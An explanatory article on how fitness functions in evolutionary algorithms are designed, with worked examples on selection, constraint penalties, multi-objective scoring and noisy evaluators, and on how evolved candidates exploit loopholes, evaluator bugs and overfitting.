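# Fitness functions in evolutionary algorithms: how they are defined for investing and other problems, and how they are gamed

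## What is an evolutionary algorithm, and what does its fitness function do?

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem, which might be crew schedules, lens designs, computer programs or rules for buying and selling shares. A fitness function scores each candidate. The algorithm copies the high scorers, varies the copies, scores the results and repeats, often for hundreds of rounds. Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, trace the idea to the late 1950s.

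Evolutionary algorithms are attractive because a designer needs to know only how to score an attempt at the problem, not how to solve it. Relying on the score is also risky. Eiben and Schoenauer point out in *Evolutionary Computing* that the fitness function is very often the only information the algorithm has about the problem. Anything the designer wanted but left out of the score has no effect on the search.

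### The loop

The designer of an evolutionary algorithm first has to decide how to encode a candidate solution. *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) gives the example of a robot that must get from an entrance to an exit in at most 100 moves. Each move can be encoded in two bits (00 for backward, 01 for left, 10 for forward, 11 for right), so a string of 200 bits describes a whole route. The route's fitness score depends on how close to the exit the robot finishes.

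The number of bit patterns does not always match the number of values a setting can take. If a setting has 1,200 possible values, ten bits give too few patterns (1,024), and eleven give 2,048, which leaves 848 patterns that stand for nothing. The designer can leave those patterns unscored, give them the worst possible score, or let some values have two patterns each. *A genetic algorithm tutorial* (Whitley, 1994) treats this choice as part of designing the scoring code, so the designer makes some decisions about what to reward before the search starts.

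With an encoding in hand, the simplest version runs like this:

1. Fill a population with random candidates.
2. Score each one with the fitness function.
3. Select two parents at random, with better odds for higher scores. The same candidate can be a parent many times.
4. Recombine the parents by crossover: cut both strings at the same random point and exchange the tails, which gives two offspring.
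5. Mutate the offspring by flipping each bit with a small probability, for instance one in a thousand.
6. Once there are enough offspring, replace the old population with them and go back to step 2. Stop when the budget of time or evaluations runs out, or when the best score has not improved for a while.

Step 6 has many variants. Some algorithms make parents and offspring compete for the same places, and some replace one candidate at a time. Many always keep the best candidate found so far, so the top score can never fall.

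### One generation by hand

*Sample Trace of the Genetic Algorithm* presents David Goldberg's example of a round small enough to follow on paper, using four strings of five bits. Each string is a binary number x, and its score is x². The best possible string is 11111, which is 31 and scores 961, but the search starts from four random strings.

| String | x | Score (x²) | Share of total | Expected copies | Copies drawn |
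|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 0.49 | 1.97 | 2 |
| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 0.31 | 1.23 | 1 |

The average score is 292.5. A string's expected number of copies among the four parents is its score divided by that average. The random draw came close to these expected numbers, with two copies of 11000 and none of 01000.

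The algorithm next pairs the parents for crossover. Cutting 0110|1 and 1100|0 after the fourth bit and exchanging the tails gives 01100 and 11001. Cutting 11|000 and 10|011 after the second bit gives 11011 and 10000. The new strings score 144, 625, 729 and 256, so the average has risen from 292.5 to 438.5 and the best score from 576 to 729. Most of the rise in the average came from selection, since the four chosen parents already averaged 420.5. Crossover produced the new best string, 11011, by joining the first two bits of one parent to the last three of the other.

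At one flip per thousand bits, mutation would probably change none of the twenty bits, but the search still depends on it. Only one of the new strings, 01100, has a 1 in the third place, and it is now the weakest of the four. It has about a 71% chance of leaving no copies in the next draw. If it leaves none, crossover alone could not produce 11111, because only a mutation could bring back the missing 1. John Holland, who developed genetic algorithms at the University of Michigan in the 1960s and 1970s, gave mutation this role, and Mitchell compares it to an insurance policy.

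Holland also proposed an explanation for why the procedure should work. For example, two of the original strings fit the pattern "starts with 1". Their average score of 468.5 is 1.6 times the population's, so selection should raise the number of strings with that pattern from two to about 3.2 (the draw gave three). His schema theorem generalises this calculation to show that short patterns that stay above average receive exponentially more trials over time, after allowing for the copies that crossover and mutation break up. Researchers have long disputed how far the theorem's assumptions hold in real runs, and it does not guarantee that the good patterns will combine into the best solution.

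### How a score becomes offspring

Crossover and mutation work the same way on good and bad candidates. The score affects only selection (and, in some variants, replacement), where it sets a candidate's odds of leaving descendants. Whitley calls the raw score the "evaluation" and uses "fitness" for the share of reproductive opportunities a candidate gets from it, which always depends on the rest of the population. Many writers use the two words interchangeably, and "fitness function" usually means the rule that produces the raw score.

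There are several ways to get from one to the other. Fitness-proportional selection, used above, gives each candidate a probability equal to its score divided by the total. Rank-based selection sorts the candidates and looks only at their places. In the linear version, with N candidates ranked from i = 0 (worst) to N − 1 (best), the probability is

P(i) = (2 − s)/N + 2i(s − 1)/(N(N − 1)),

where the designer sets s above 1 and at most 2, and higher values favour the best more strongly. Tournament selection needs no formula at all: draw a few candidates at random and take the best of them. With four strings there are six possible pairs. The top string wins three of them, the next wins two, the next one, and the worst none.

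| String | Score | Proportional | Linear rank (s = 2) | Tournament of two | Proportional, 1,000 added to every score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11000 | 576 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 10011 | 361 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 01101 | 169 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 01000 | 64 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |

The rank and tournament columns agree because linear ranking and two-way tournaments are identical in expectation, as Goldberg and Deb proved in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*.

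The last column shows a weakness of proportional selection. Adding 1,000 to every score leaves the differences between strings unchanged but makes their chances of selection nearly equal. The lecture slides *Evolutionary Computing*, adapted from a textbook by Eiben and Smith, list this among the method's known problems, along with the loss of selection pressure late in a run, when all the scores are similar. According to Goldberg and Deb's formulas, in a population of 256 with evenly spread scores, linear ranking takes about ten generations to fill the population with copies of the best candidate, while proportional selection takes roughly 1,400.

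The opposite problem is a single enormous score. If a fault in the scoring code multiplied the score of 11000 by ten, that string would have a 91% chance of being selected under proportional selection. Under ranking or tournaments, its chance would stay at 50%, because it already ranked first. These methods, of which tournaments are the most widely used, therefore slow the spread of a candidate with a freak score, but they don't stop it, because they favor the top candidate regardless of why it scored highest.

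### What can evolve

The main types of evolutionary algorithm differ mostly in what they evolve. Holland's genetic algorithms evolve strings and rely on crossover. In Germany, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel invented evolution strategies, which evolve lists of real numbers by adding small random amounts to them. Each candidate also includes the typical size of its own mutations, which evolves too. Lawrence Fogel's evolutionary programming began with finite state machines, which move between a fixed set of states, and used mutation without crossover. Genetic programming, which John Koza developed around the start of the 1990s, evolves programs and formulas. Since then, researchers have mostly regarded all four as variants of one method.

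Genetic programming needs a way to cut and join formulas without producing nonsense, and the usual answer is to store them as trees. Allen and Karjalainen (1999), in *Using genetic algorithms to find technical trading rules*, evolved rules that give a daily buy or sell signal for a share index. One simple rule signals "buy" when the average price over the past 50 days is below today's price. As a tree it looks like this:

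```
          <
        /   \
  average   price
     |
     50
```

The computer works upwards from the bottom: it takes the 50-day average, compares it with today's price and returns true or false at the top. Larger rules join such conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and crossover exchanges whole branches:

```
Parents:       and            or
              /   \          /  \
             A     B        C    D

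Offspring:     and            or
              /   \          /  \
             A     C        B    D

A: the 50-day average is below today's price
B: today's price is below the lowest of the past 10 days
C: today's price is above the highest of the past 30 days
D: today's price is below the lowest of the past 5 days
```

The first offspring signals "buy" only when the price is above both its 50-day average and its 30-day high, a rule that neither parent contained. The algorithm can swap B and C because both are true-or-false conditions. It swaps only branches of the same type, since putting a price where "and" needs a truth value would make the rule meaningless. To mutate a rule, it replaces an old branch with a random new one. A language model can now replace crossover and mutation by writing the new candidates, while scoring and selection stay the same.

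### When the method suits a problem

Whitley describes the typical problem as a black box with a row of dials and a single output, the score. If the score changes smoothly with the dials and the designer can calculate its slope, older methods that follow the slope uphill are usually faster. Evolutionary algorithms are used when the score jumps, has no usable slope, or has many local peaks on which a hill-climber would get stuck. Genetic programming is also used when nobody knows in advance what form the answer should take. Allen and Karjalainen say they chose it for this reason, since a conventional search would have required them to fix the form of the trading rule before tuning its numbers.

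One of Koza's tests compared genetic programming with blind search. The task was to find the correct truth table for a circuit with six binary inputs and one output. Such a table has 64 answers, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible tables. Genetic programming had a 99% chance of finding the correct one within 160,000 candidates. The best of ten million random tables had 52 of the 64 answers right.

Evolutionary algorithms also have considerable drawbacks. No general result guarantees that the search will reach the best solution, and a population that loses its variety too early can settle on a point that is not even a local peak. Every generation also needs a full set of new scores, and Eiben and Schoenauer estimate that scoring takes 99% of the computation in most real problems. If each evaluation takes an hour, 50 generations of 200 candidates take 10,000 hours, which is more than a year. Designers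 are therefore under constant pressure to use a cruder score that is quicker to compute. Because chance plays such a large part, a single run proves little, and Eiben and Schoenauer describe fifteen or more independent runs as typical practice.

There is also a theoretical limit. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. In symbols, for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂ that never score the same candidate twice,

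Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over every possible fitness function f on a finite set of candidates, and d is the list of scores seen in the first m evaluations. A tiny case shows why. Let there be three candidates, each scoring 0 or 1, which makes eight possible fitness functions. Suppose the first candidate scores 1. Four functions remain, and the second candidate scores 1 in exactly two of them, as does the third. The score already seen is no help in deciding where to look next. Averaged over everything, then, an evolutionary algorithm does no better than random search, and a hill-climber no better than an algorithm that walks downhill. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) puts it as a balance of wins and losses against random search, each weighted by its size.

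Nobody disputes the proof, but researchers disagree about how much it matters in practice. Wolpert and Macready conclude that a designer must match the algorithm to the problem, and they warn against generalising from good results on a few test problems. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, replies that standard algorithms already match the kind of problem people want to solve. He relies on a sharper version of the theorem, which states that algorithms tie on a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that any reshuffling of the scores among the candidates gives a function that is also in the set. For the x² example, that set would contain all 32! ways of assigning 32 scores to 32 strings. In almost all of them, similar strings have unrelated scores, and nobody has a reason to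 search such a function. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, likewise conclude that the problem classes of practical interest are unlikely to meet the condition.

McDermott seems right that the theorem is no reason to avoid evolutionary algorithms. But his argument applies only to problems where similar candidates tend to have related scores, and a designer may not know whether a new problem is like that.

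### Goal, fitness function and evaluator

A fitness score depends on three separate things. The intended goal is what the designer wants, such as a robot that walks steadily. The fitness function is the rule for scoring, such as the distance the robot covers before it falls. The evaluator is whatever computes that score. For the robot, it is a physics simulator and the code that measures the distance, while in other problems it might rely on a file of past prices or a human judge. Selection responds to the number the evaluator returns, so the goal and the fitness function matter only to the extent that they affect that number.

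Gaming a fitness function means scoring well in a way that does not serve the intended goal. This requires no intention on the candidate's part. Variation produces a high-scoring candidate by chance, and selection multiplies it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from dozens of researchers and reports that the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what people meant to select and what they did select. This mismatch can arise in three ways.

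A loophole is a gap in the definition of the score. The evaluator computes the score correctly, but the score rewards the wrong thing. Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures that jump, so he scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced a tall tower that never moved.

An evaluator fault is a bug, a leak or an unrealistic assumption that makes a candidate score better than it should. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Some candidates applied a force too large for the computer to store, so its value rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft and gave these candidates perfect scores.

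Overfitting means scoring well by matching patterns that occur by chance in the scoring data and do not recur in new data. If you toss a fair coin ten times and score every possible sequence of ten heads or tails by how many tosses it matches, one of the 1,024 sequences will score ten out of ten. On the next ten tosses, that sequence will match five on average, like any other.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod encountered a milder problem related to overfitting when he evolved strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or betray each other. He scored the strategies against eight fixed opponents, chosen because results against them predicted results against all 63 entries in an earlier tournament. The search often found strategies that scored higher than Tit for Tat, the simple strategy that had won the tournament,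 by exploiting weaknesses in several of the eight. Mitchell cautions that these strategies would not necessarily do well against other opponents. The weaknesses were real, so the high scores weren't luck, but they depended partly on which opponents Axelrod had chosen.

Rescoring the winner helps to distinguish the three problems. If its score collapses after someone repairs the evaluator, the evaluator was at fault. If it collapses out-of-sample, on data that played no part in creating or choosing the candidate, the search overfitted. If the score survives both checks but nobody wants the result, that suggests a loophole. The checks can miss a problem when the new data has the same flaw as the old. In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, evolved neural networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best ones ignored the objects almost entirely. The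 program always alternated food and poison, so a network could score perfectly by doing the opposite of whatever had last earned it a reward. Fresh trials from the same program would have alternated too, so the networks would have passed.

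## How is a practical problem turned into a fitness function?

The designer of a fitness function has to turn a practical aim, such as packing a van well or walking without falling, into a number. This means deciding what a candidate can express, what to measure, how to handle candidates that break the rules, how to trade one aim against another, and how much computation to use for each score. Each choice affects which candidates are selected.

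### What a candidate can express

An evolutionary search can find only solutions that its encoding can represent. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) met this limit in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, which tested AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes the candidate programs. One problem called for arrangements of points and lines in which as many points as possible lie on lines. Rounding errors can make it impossible to tell whether a point is exactly on a line or just beside it, so they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This made the score exact but excluded some arrangements that do not fit on such a grid.

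A candidate can also be a procedure for producing a solution instead of the solution itself. Suppose the goal is a network with as many links as possible and no short loops. The designer could evolve the network itself, a program that prints a network, or a program that searches for one. Georgiev and colleagues usually chose the last option. Each program got a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its score was the score of the best object it produced. One slow call to the language model could therefore lead to millions of fast trials. This score measures how useful a program is at that point in the run, not how good it is in general. A program that is excellent at improving a nearly finished object may be useless from a random start.

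### Graded scores and pass-or-fail scores

The measure closest to the goal is often a poor fitness function. In bin packing, the goal is to fit a set of objects into as few bins as possible, so the obvious score is the number of bins used. Michalewicz, in *The Significance of the Evaluation Function in Evolutionary Algorithms*, quotes Emanuel Falkenauer's objection that only a handful of packings use the minimum number of bins, while an enormous number use one more and all score the same. Selection can't favor any of these over the others, so the algorithm finds an optimal packing only by luck.

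Falkenauer replaced the count with a score to be maximised,

f = (1/N) × Σ (Fᵢ/C)ᵏ,

where N is the number of bins used, Fᵢ is the total size of the objects in bin i, C is the capacity of a bin and k is a constant above 1. Take three bins of capacity 10 and set k to 2. If they hold 9, 9 and 2, the score is (0.81 + 0.81 + 0.04)/3 = 0.55. If they hold 7, 7 and 6, it is 0.45. Both packings use three bins, but the first has one that is nearly empty, and the search may soon be able to do without it.

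The new score can rank a packing above one that uses fewer bins. Suppose the objects have sizes 5, 5, 1 and 1. One packing uses three bins, with the two large objects together and each small one alone. Another uses two bins, each with one large and one small object. With k = 2 the two-bin packing scores higher, 0.36 to 0.34, but with k = 3 the three-bin packing does, 0.33 to 0.22. The best packing, with the large objects in one bin and the small ones in another, ranks first in both cases. A designer who adds guidance to a score has to check that it hasn't changed the order of the candidates that matter.

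Georgiev and colleagues give a geometric example. Can seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 all touch one another? They could have scored an arrangement by the number of touching cylinders, with minus infinity for an illegal arrangement. Under that score, a near miss of a thousandth of a radius is worth no more than a gap of ten. Instead they used the fact that two such cylinders touch exactly when their axes are 2 apart, and minimised

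loss = Σ (2 − distance between the axes)²

over all pairs. A pair whose axes are 2.5 apart adds 0.25 to the loss, and moving them to 2.1 apart cuts that to 0.01. Every small movement in the right direction now improves the score. The authors found that this graded score made the search faster and more successful.

With seven cylinders, AlphaEvolve brought the loss down to about 10⁻²³ in two hours, which leaves no pair off by more than a few trillionths of a radius. This is not a proof, but other mathematicians had already proved that seven is possible, using about four months of computing time for one solution. With eight cylinders, the loss got no lower than 0.003, or roughly a hundredth of a radius per pair. Eight should be harder because an arrangement of n cylinders has 4n − 6 adjustable quantities and must satisfy n(n − 1)/2 conditions, one per pair. Seven cylinders have 22 quantities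 and 21 conditions, but eight have more conditions (28) than quantities (26). As a safeguard, the evaluator checked that the cylinders met inside a cube with sides of 100, because rounding errors could otherwise have improved the score of nearly parallel cylinders.

A graded score can lead a search very close to a solution that does not exist. In another of their problems, Georgiev and colleagues wanted sets of points in which no k points form a convex polygon, and they scored each set by the number of such polygons it contained. For every k up to 8, AlphaEvolve found a set of 2ᵏ⁻² + 1 points with only one. For k = 4, 5 and 6, mathematicians have proved that a set of that size always contains at least one, so reaching zero was impossible, but the score alone could not have shown this.

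### When progress misleads

Some fitness functions score the final solution correctly but give low scores to the steps needed to reach it. Researchers call such problems deceptive. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare them to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. You have to push your fingers further in before you can get them out, and that would lower a score based on how far out they are.

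The main experiment used a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steered the robot, using six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest wall and four that indicated the direction of the exit. In one set of runs, the fitness function rewarded a robot for finishing close to the exit. The maze had dead ends that ran towards the exit and stopped just short of it, so robots that finished there scored well. Any robot on the true route had to score worse before it could score better.

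In a second set of runs, the exit played no part in selection. The evaluator scored each robot on novelty, defined as the average distance from its finishing point to the k nearest finishing points of other robots:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour. The comparison included the current population and an archive of earlier robots that had been novel in their time. A robot that stopped in a crowded corner scored close to zero, and one that stopped where no robot had been before scored well. The program checked separately whether any robot had reached the exit. A third set of runs selected robots at random.

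| Map | Distance to exit | Novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not run |

On the medium map, both scores worked, but rewarding closeness to the exit took 56,334 evaluations on average, while rewarding novelty took 18,274. On the hard map, rewarding closeness was no better than selecting at random.

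The last row shows the main limit of novelty search. Without the two walls, robots could wander into empty space, where there was always somewhere new to stop, and earn high novelty scores without learning anything about the maze. In the closed maze, they could keep finishing in new places only by getting better at steering round walls.

Novelty search also depends on what the designer counts as a difference. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 positions along its route instead of by its finishing point, the results hardly changed. When they described it only by its final distance from the exit, the search solved the hard map in 11 of 40 runs. This description treated robots that finished equally far from the exit as the same, even if they were at opposite ends of the maze.

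The experiment shows that a sensible-looking measure of progress can be worthless. It is weaker evidence that novelty search works in general, because Lehman and Stanley designed the hard map to be deceptive and described each candidate's behaviour by where it finished, in a task about reaching a particular point. The effect is not confined to mazes, though, as they also report that novelty search produced two-legged walkers that went significantly further than those selected for distance. They recommend the method where the usual score is deceptive, behaviour is easy to describe and the problem itself limits what candidates can do, rather than as a cure-all.

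### Candidates that break the rules

Most practical problems have constraints. Suppose a bag can hold a weight of 10, and there are three items: A (value 10, weight 6), B (value 7, weight 5) and C (value 4, weight 4). The goal is to find the most valuable packing that fits. Three bits, one per item, encode each of the eight possible packings. The best packing that fits is A with C (value 14, weight 10). A with B (value 17, weight 11) and all three items together (value 21, weight 15) are worth more but are too heavy.

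Crossover and mutation will keep producing overweight packings, and the fitness function has to give them some score. The most common method is a penalty. According to Coello Coello (2002), in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, the idea goes back to Richard Courant in the 1940s. Here the penalised score would be

score = value − r × (weight above 10),

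where r is the penalty per unit of excess weight. If r is 1, both overweight packings score 16 and beat the best legal one. This is a loophole: the penalty works as a price, and at 1 per unit the extra weight is worth paying for. For the legal packing to win, 17 − r and 21 − 5r must both be below 14. The second condition requires r to be above 1.4 and the first requires it to be above 3, so the penalty must exceed 3.

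| Packing | Value | Excess weight | Score, r = 1 | Score, r = 3.1 | Rejection | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| B, C | 11 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A, B | 17 | 1 | 16 | 13.9 | 0 | 10 |
| A, B, C | 21 | 5 | 16 | 5.5 | 0 | 14 |

A very large penalty would be safer in one respect. No packing is worth more than 21, so a penalty of 21 per unit is certain to be enough. Georgiev and colleagues used this reasoning in a problem about sets of whole numbers. The reward could never exceed 1 and each forbidden pair subtracted 1 from the score, so any set with a positive score was legal.

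But heavy penalties make some problems harder to search. The packing of B and C is legal and scores 11. Removing either item lowers the score, and adding A makes the bag overweight, so this packing is a local peak. A search that changes one item at a time can get from there to A with C in two steps, either through C alone, which scores 4, or through all three items. With r = 3.1, the three-item packing scores 5.5 and is the better intermediate step. With r = 21, it scores −84, so the search will almost never take that route. Coello Coello therefore recommends the minimum penalty rule, which keeps the penalty just above the level at which illegal candidates win. He adds that the problem is serious because the best solution often lies at the edge of what is allowed, as it does here.

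The rule is hard to apply because finding the threshold of 3 required knowing the values of the overweight packings and of the best legal one, and a designer who already knew the best legal packing would not need to search for it. Some methods instead adjust the penalty during the run. One version of Joines and Houck's method multiplies the amount of violation by half the generation number, so the penalty in the packing example would exceed 3 after the sixth generation. Bean and Hadj-Alouane's method lowers the penalty when the best candidate has been legal for several generations in a row and raises it when the best candidate has been illegal for the same number of generations.

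The form of the penalty matters as well as its size. A flat penalty for overweight packings would have to exceed 7, and it would always rank the packing that is 5 over the limit above the one that is 1 over, because it would subtract the same amount from both. Coello Coello cites earlier research by Richardson and colleagues, which found that penalties based on how far a solution is from being legal work better than penalties that only count broken rules.

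Outright rejection, sometimes called the death penalty, gives every illegal candidate a score of zero or discards it. This needs no tuning and avoids having to measure the violation. It would work well in the packing example, because six of the eight packings are legal. Where legal candidates are rare, the first random population may contain none, so every candidate scores zero and selection has no effect. Michalewicz concludes that most real applications need to keep illegal candidates in the population. In one exception, Georgiev and colleagues gave a score of minus infinity to any illegal arrangement of small squares inside a larger one, and AlphaEvolve still matched the best known arrangements for seven numbers of squares, though not for some larger numbers.

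Repair turns an illegal candidate into a legal one before scoring it. One method, which Michalewicz describes, sorts the items by value per unit of weight (here A, B, C) and goes down the list, packing each item that the candidate includes if there is still room. The candidate with all three items becomes A with C, because after A is packed there is room for C but not for B. The candidate with A and B becomes A alone. No string of bits can produce an overweight bag, so the fitness function doesn't need a penalty for excess weight.

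Repair favours some solutions before selection begins, because two strings now lead to A with C, two lead to A alone, and only one leads to each of the other legal packings. That helps in this example, but Coello Coello warns that a strong bias can harm the search. The designer also has to decide whether the repaired version should replace the original in the population or be used only to score it. Orvosh and Davis reported the best results when 5% of repaired candidates replaced their originals. Michalewicz found 15% best on a different type of problem, and thinks the best figure probably depends on the problem.

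The same choices arise when the candidates are programs. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, had language models evolve algorithms for networks, databases and data centres. They advise giving a faulty program a low score instead of zero, since it may contain a good idea. In one run, a program exceeded its time limit of 600 seconds, but a repaired version took 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run.

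Kalyanmoy Deb proposed a way to avoid penalties in tournament selection. A legal candidate beats an illegal one, the better score wins between two legal candidates, and the smaller violation wins between two illegal ones. Even an empty bag therefore beats an overweight one holding A and B, and no amount of value can make up for excess weight. However, the population can lose its variety early, because a few legal candidates quickly displace all the others.

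### Several aims at once

A penalty combines two aims, high value and low excess weight, into one number. A weighted sum does the same for any set of aims. When Cheng and colleagues evolved a method for reordering tables so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier computation, they scored each program by

0.95 × (share reused) + 0.05 × 1/(1 + runtime).

Such a formula sets how much of one goal can be traded for another, even if the designer hasn't worked it out. If runtime is measured in seconds, cutting it from 3 to 1 adds 0.0125 to the score, as much as reusing an extra 1.3% of the computation. For another task, Cheng and colleagues report that they struggled to decide how much weight to give an evenly shared workload relative to a fast algorithm.

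Weighted sums have a further weakness that no choice of weights can cure. Suppose five walking robots have marks out of ten for speed and steadiness:

| Robot | Speed | Steadiness | Speed weighted 0.3 | Speed weighted 0.5 | Speed weighted 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Q | 8 | 2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| S | 4 | 3 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
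| T | 1 | 10 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Robot R is the only one that is reasonably good at both aims, and it may well be the one the designer wants, but it never wins, whatever the weights. The two weights add up to 1, so one of them is at least 0.5, and the specialist in that aim scores at least 5.5, while R always scores 5.

One robot dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. R dominates S, and nothing dominates P, Q, R or T. These four form the Pareto front, the set of candidates that can be improved on one aim only by doing worse on another. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) sets out the theorems that relate the front to weighted sums. If all the weights are positive, the winner of a weighted sum is always on the front. But every candidate on the front is guaranteed to win under some choice of weights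 only if a convexity condition holds, which roughly means that the front bulges outwards. If R had scored 6 on both aims, the front would have bulged enough for equal weights to pick R. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains that a weighted sum finds only the extremes of a front that curves inwards. Other formulas can do better. For example, scoring each robot by its lower mark would pick R, which would get 5, while S would get 3, Q would get 2 and the two specialists would get 1 each.

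Pareto selection puts off the choice of a formula and keeps the whole front. The standard algorithm is NSGA-II, which Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, introduced. *Mathematical Runtime Analysis for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2021) cites a survey which found that most evolutionary algorithms for several aims build on it. In each generation it chooses the survivors like this:

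1. Put the parents and their offspring into one pool.
2. Find all the candidates that nothing in the pool dominates. They form the first layer. Set them aside, find the undominated candidates among the rest, and continue until every candidate belongs to a layer.
3. Fill the next population layer by layer, starting with the first.
4. If a layer is too large for the places left, prefer the candidates with the most space around them.

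The measure of space in step 4 is called crowding distance. For each aim, the algorithm sorts the layer, takes the gap between a candidate's two neighbours and divides it by the full range. It then adds up the results. Suppose there are only three places for the four robots in the first layer. Q's neighbours are P and R, so its distance is (10 − 5)/9 + (5 − 1)/9 = 1. R's neighbours are Q and T, so its distance is (8 − 1)/9 + (10 − 2)/9 = 1.67. P and T are at the ends, and the algorithm gives end points an infinite distance, as *Illustrating the Efficiency of Popular Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms Using Runtime Analysis* (2024) describes. The algorithm therefore drops Q and keeps P, T and R, the robot that no weighted sum could select.

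Protecting end points can also preserve useless solutions. A robot that never moves cannot fall over, so if no moving robot is as steady, NSGA-II will keep the motionless one generation after generation. The designer still has to weigh speed against steadiness when choosing a robot from the final front, but by then has real examples to compare.

Pareto selection works less well as the number of aims grows. If two candidates have independent random scores on m aims, the chance that one dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)ᵐ, which is one in two for two aims and one in 512 for ten. With ten aims, almost every candidate lands in the first layer, so the sorting in step 2 does little to separate them. *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (2022) proves that the algorithm is inefficient when there are many aims. A later version, NSGA-III, replaces crowding distance with distances to a fixed set of reference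 lines. *Applying Evolutionary Algorithms Successfully* (2021), a guide based on industrial projects, notes that results become very difficult for people to present and judge with four or more aims. Investing usually starts with two competing aims, return and risk.

### Noisy and costly scores

Some evaluators give the same candidate a different score each time. Cheng and colleagues evolved a rule for controlling congestion in a data-centre network, using a simulator that started the traffic at slightly different random times in each test. One of the systems they tried, GEPA, compares each new program with its parent on a small sample and runs the full evaluation only if the new program scores higher. Because the scores were noisy, this filter rejected between 89% and 97% of new programs, including valid ones.

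They recommend scoring each candidate several times and using the median, which a single outlier barely affects. However, with five evaluations per candidate, the search can try only a fifth as many candidates for the same amount of computation. Removing noise at its source, where possible, takes less computation. When the score depended on how fast a program ran, Cheng and colleagues isolated the tests so that other work on the same machine would not affect the timing.

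One suggestion for scores that are slow to compute is a cascade of evaluators. A crude cost model scores every candidate, a simulator tests those that pass, and only the best are tested on the real system. If a full test takes an hour and a quick one takes a second, giving 1,000 candidates the quick test and 50 of them the full one takes about 50 hours instead of 1,000. The saving depends on how well the quick test predicts the full one. The quick test will sometimes discard the candidate that the full test would have ranked first, and it will pass some candidates that score well only because of its simplifications.

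Georgiev and colleagues wanted functions on a sphere whose highest value was as small as possible relative to their average size. Finding the highest value took a lot of computation, so they began by scoring each function on the average of its values' fourth powers, which they could compute exactly. This average gives large values extra weight without depending only on the largest one. It is always the smaller of the two measures, so a good score on it does not guarantee a low peak.

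The accuracy a simulator needs depends on which designs the search can propose. Cheng and colleagues make this point about computer systems, but it also applies elsewhere. An evolutionary algorithm will produce strange designs, and a simulator that is accurate for every design engineers normally consider may be badly wrong for the strange ones.

### Scoring candidates against each other

Some problems have no obvious fixed test. A good chess player is one who beats other players, so a designer can let the candidates play each other and use their results as the score. This is called competitive fitness, or coevolution when two or more groups evolve against each other. Beginners face other beginners, and the test gets harder as the candidates improve, so nobody has to design a series of graded opponents.

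Constraints can also compete with candidate solutions. Coello Coello describes a method by Jan Paredis that tests solutions against individual constraints. A solution gains fitness by satisfying constraints, and a constraint gains fitness when many solutions violate it. The fitness of each solution or constraint is the sum of the results of its last 25 encounters. The search therefore concentrates on the constraints that are currently hardest to satisfy, without checking every constraint each time. If all the constraints are about equally hard, this advantage disappears and the search can stall.

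Lehman and Stanley list three common problems with coevolution. The first is cycling. In rock-paper-scissors, paper spreads through a population that is mostly rock, then scissors replace paper, and rock replaces scissors. Each generation beats the one before it, but nothing improves overall. The second problem is that the two sides can settle into a mediocre balance in which neither puts pressure on the other. The third is disengagement, where one side becomes so strong that it wins every encounter. All its opponents then score zero, even those that came close, so selection can no longer favor the better ones.

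These problems arise because the scores have no fixed standard. A candidate that wins 60% of its games in generation 10 and a descendant that wins 60% in generation 100 may be equally good, or the descendant may be far better, because each score depends on who else was in the population. The novelty score in the maze experiment also depends on the other robots, since a finishing point is new only until others have reached it. A designer can restore a fixed standard by testing candidates against a set panel, like Axelrod's eight opponents. If that panel also decides which candidates survive, they can evolve to exploit its particular weaknesses, as Axelrod's did. The designer can avoid this by using the panel only to measure whether the population is improving.

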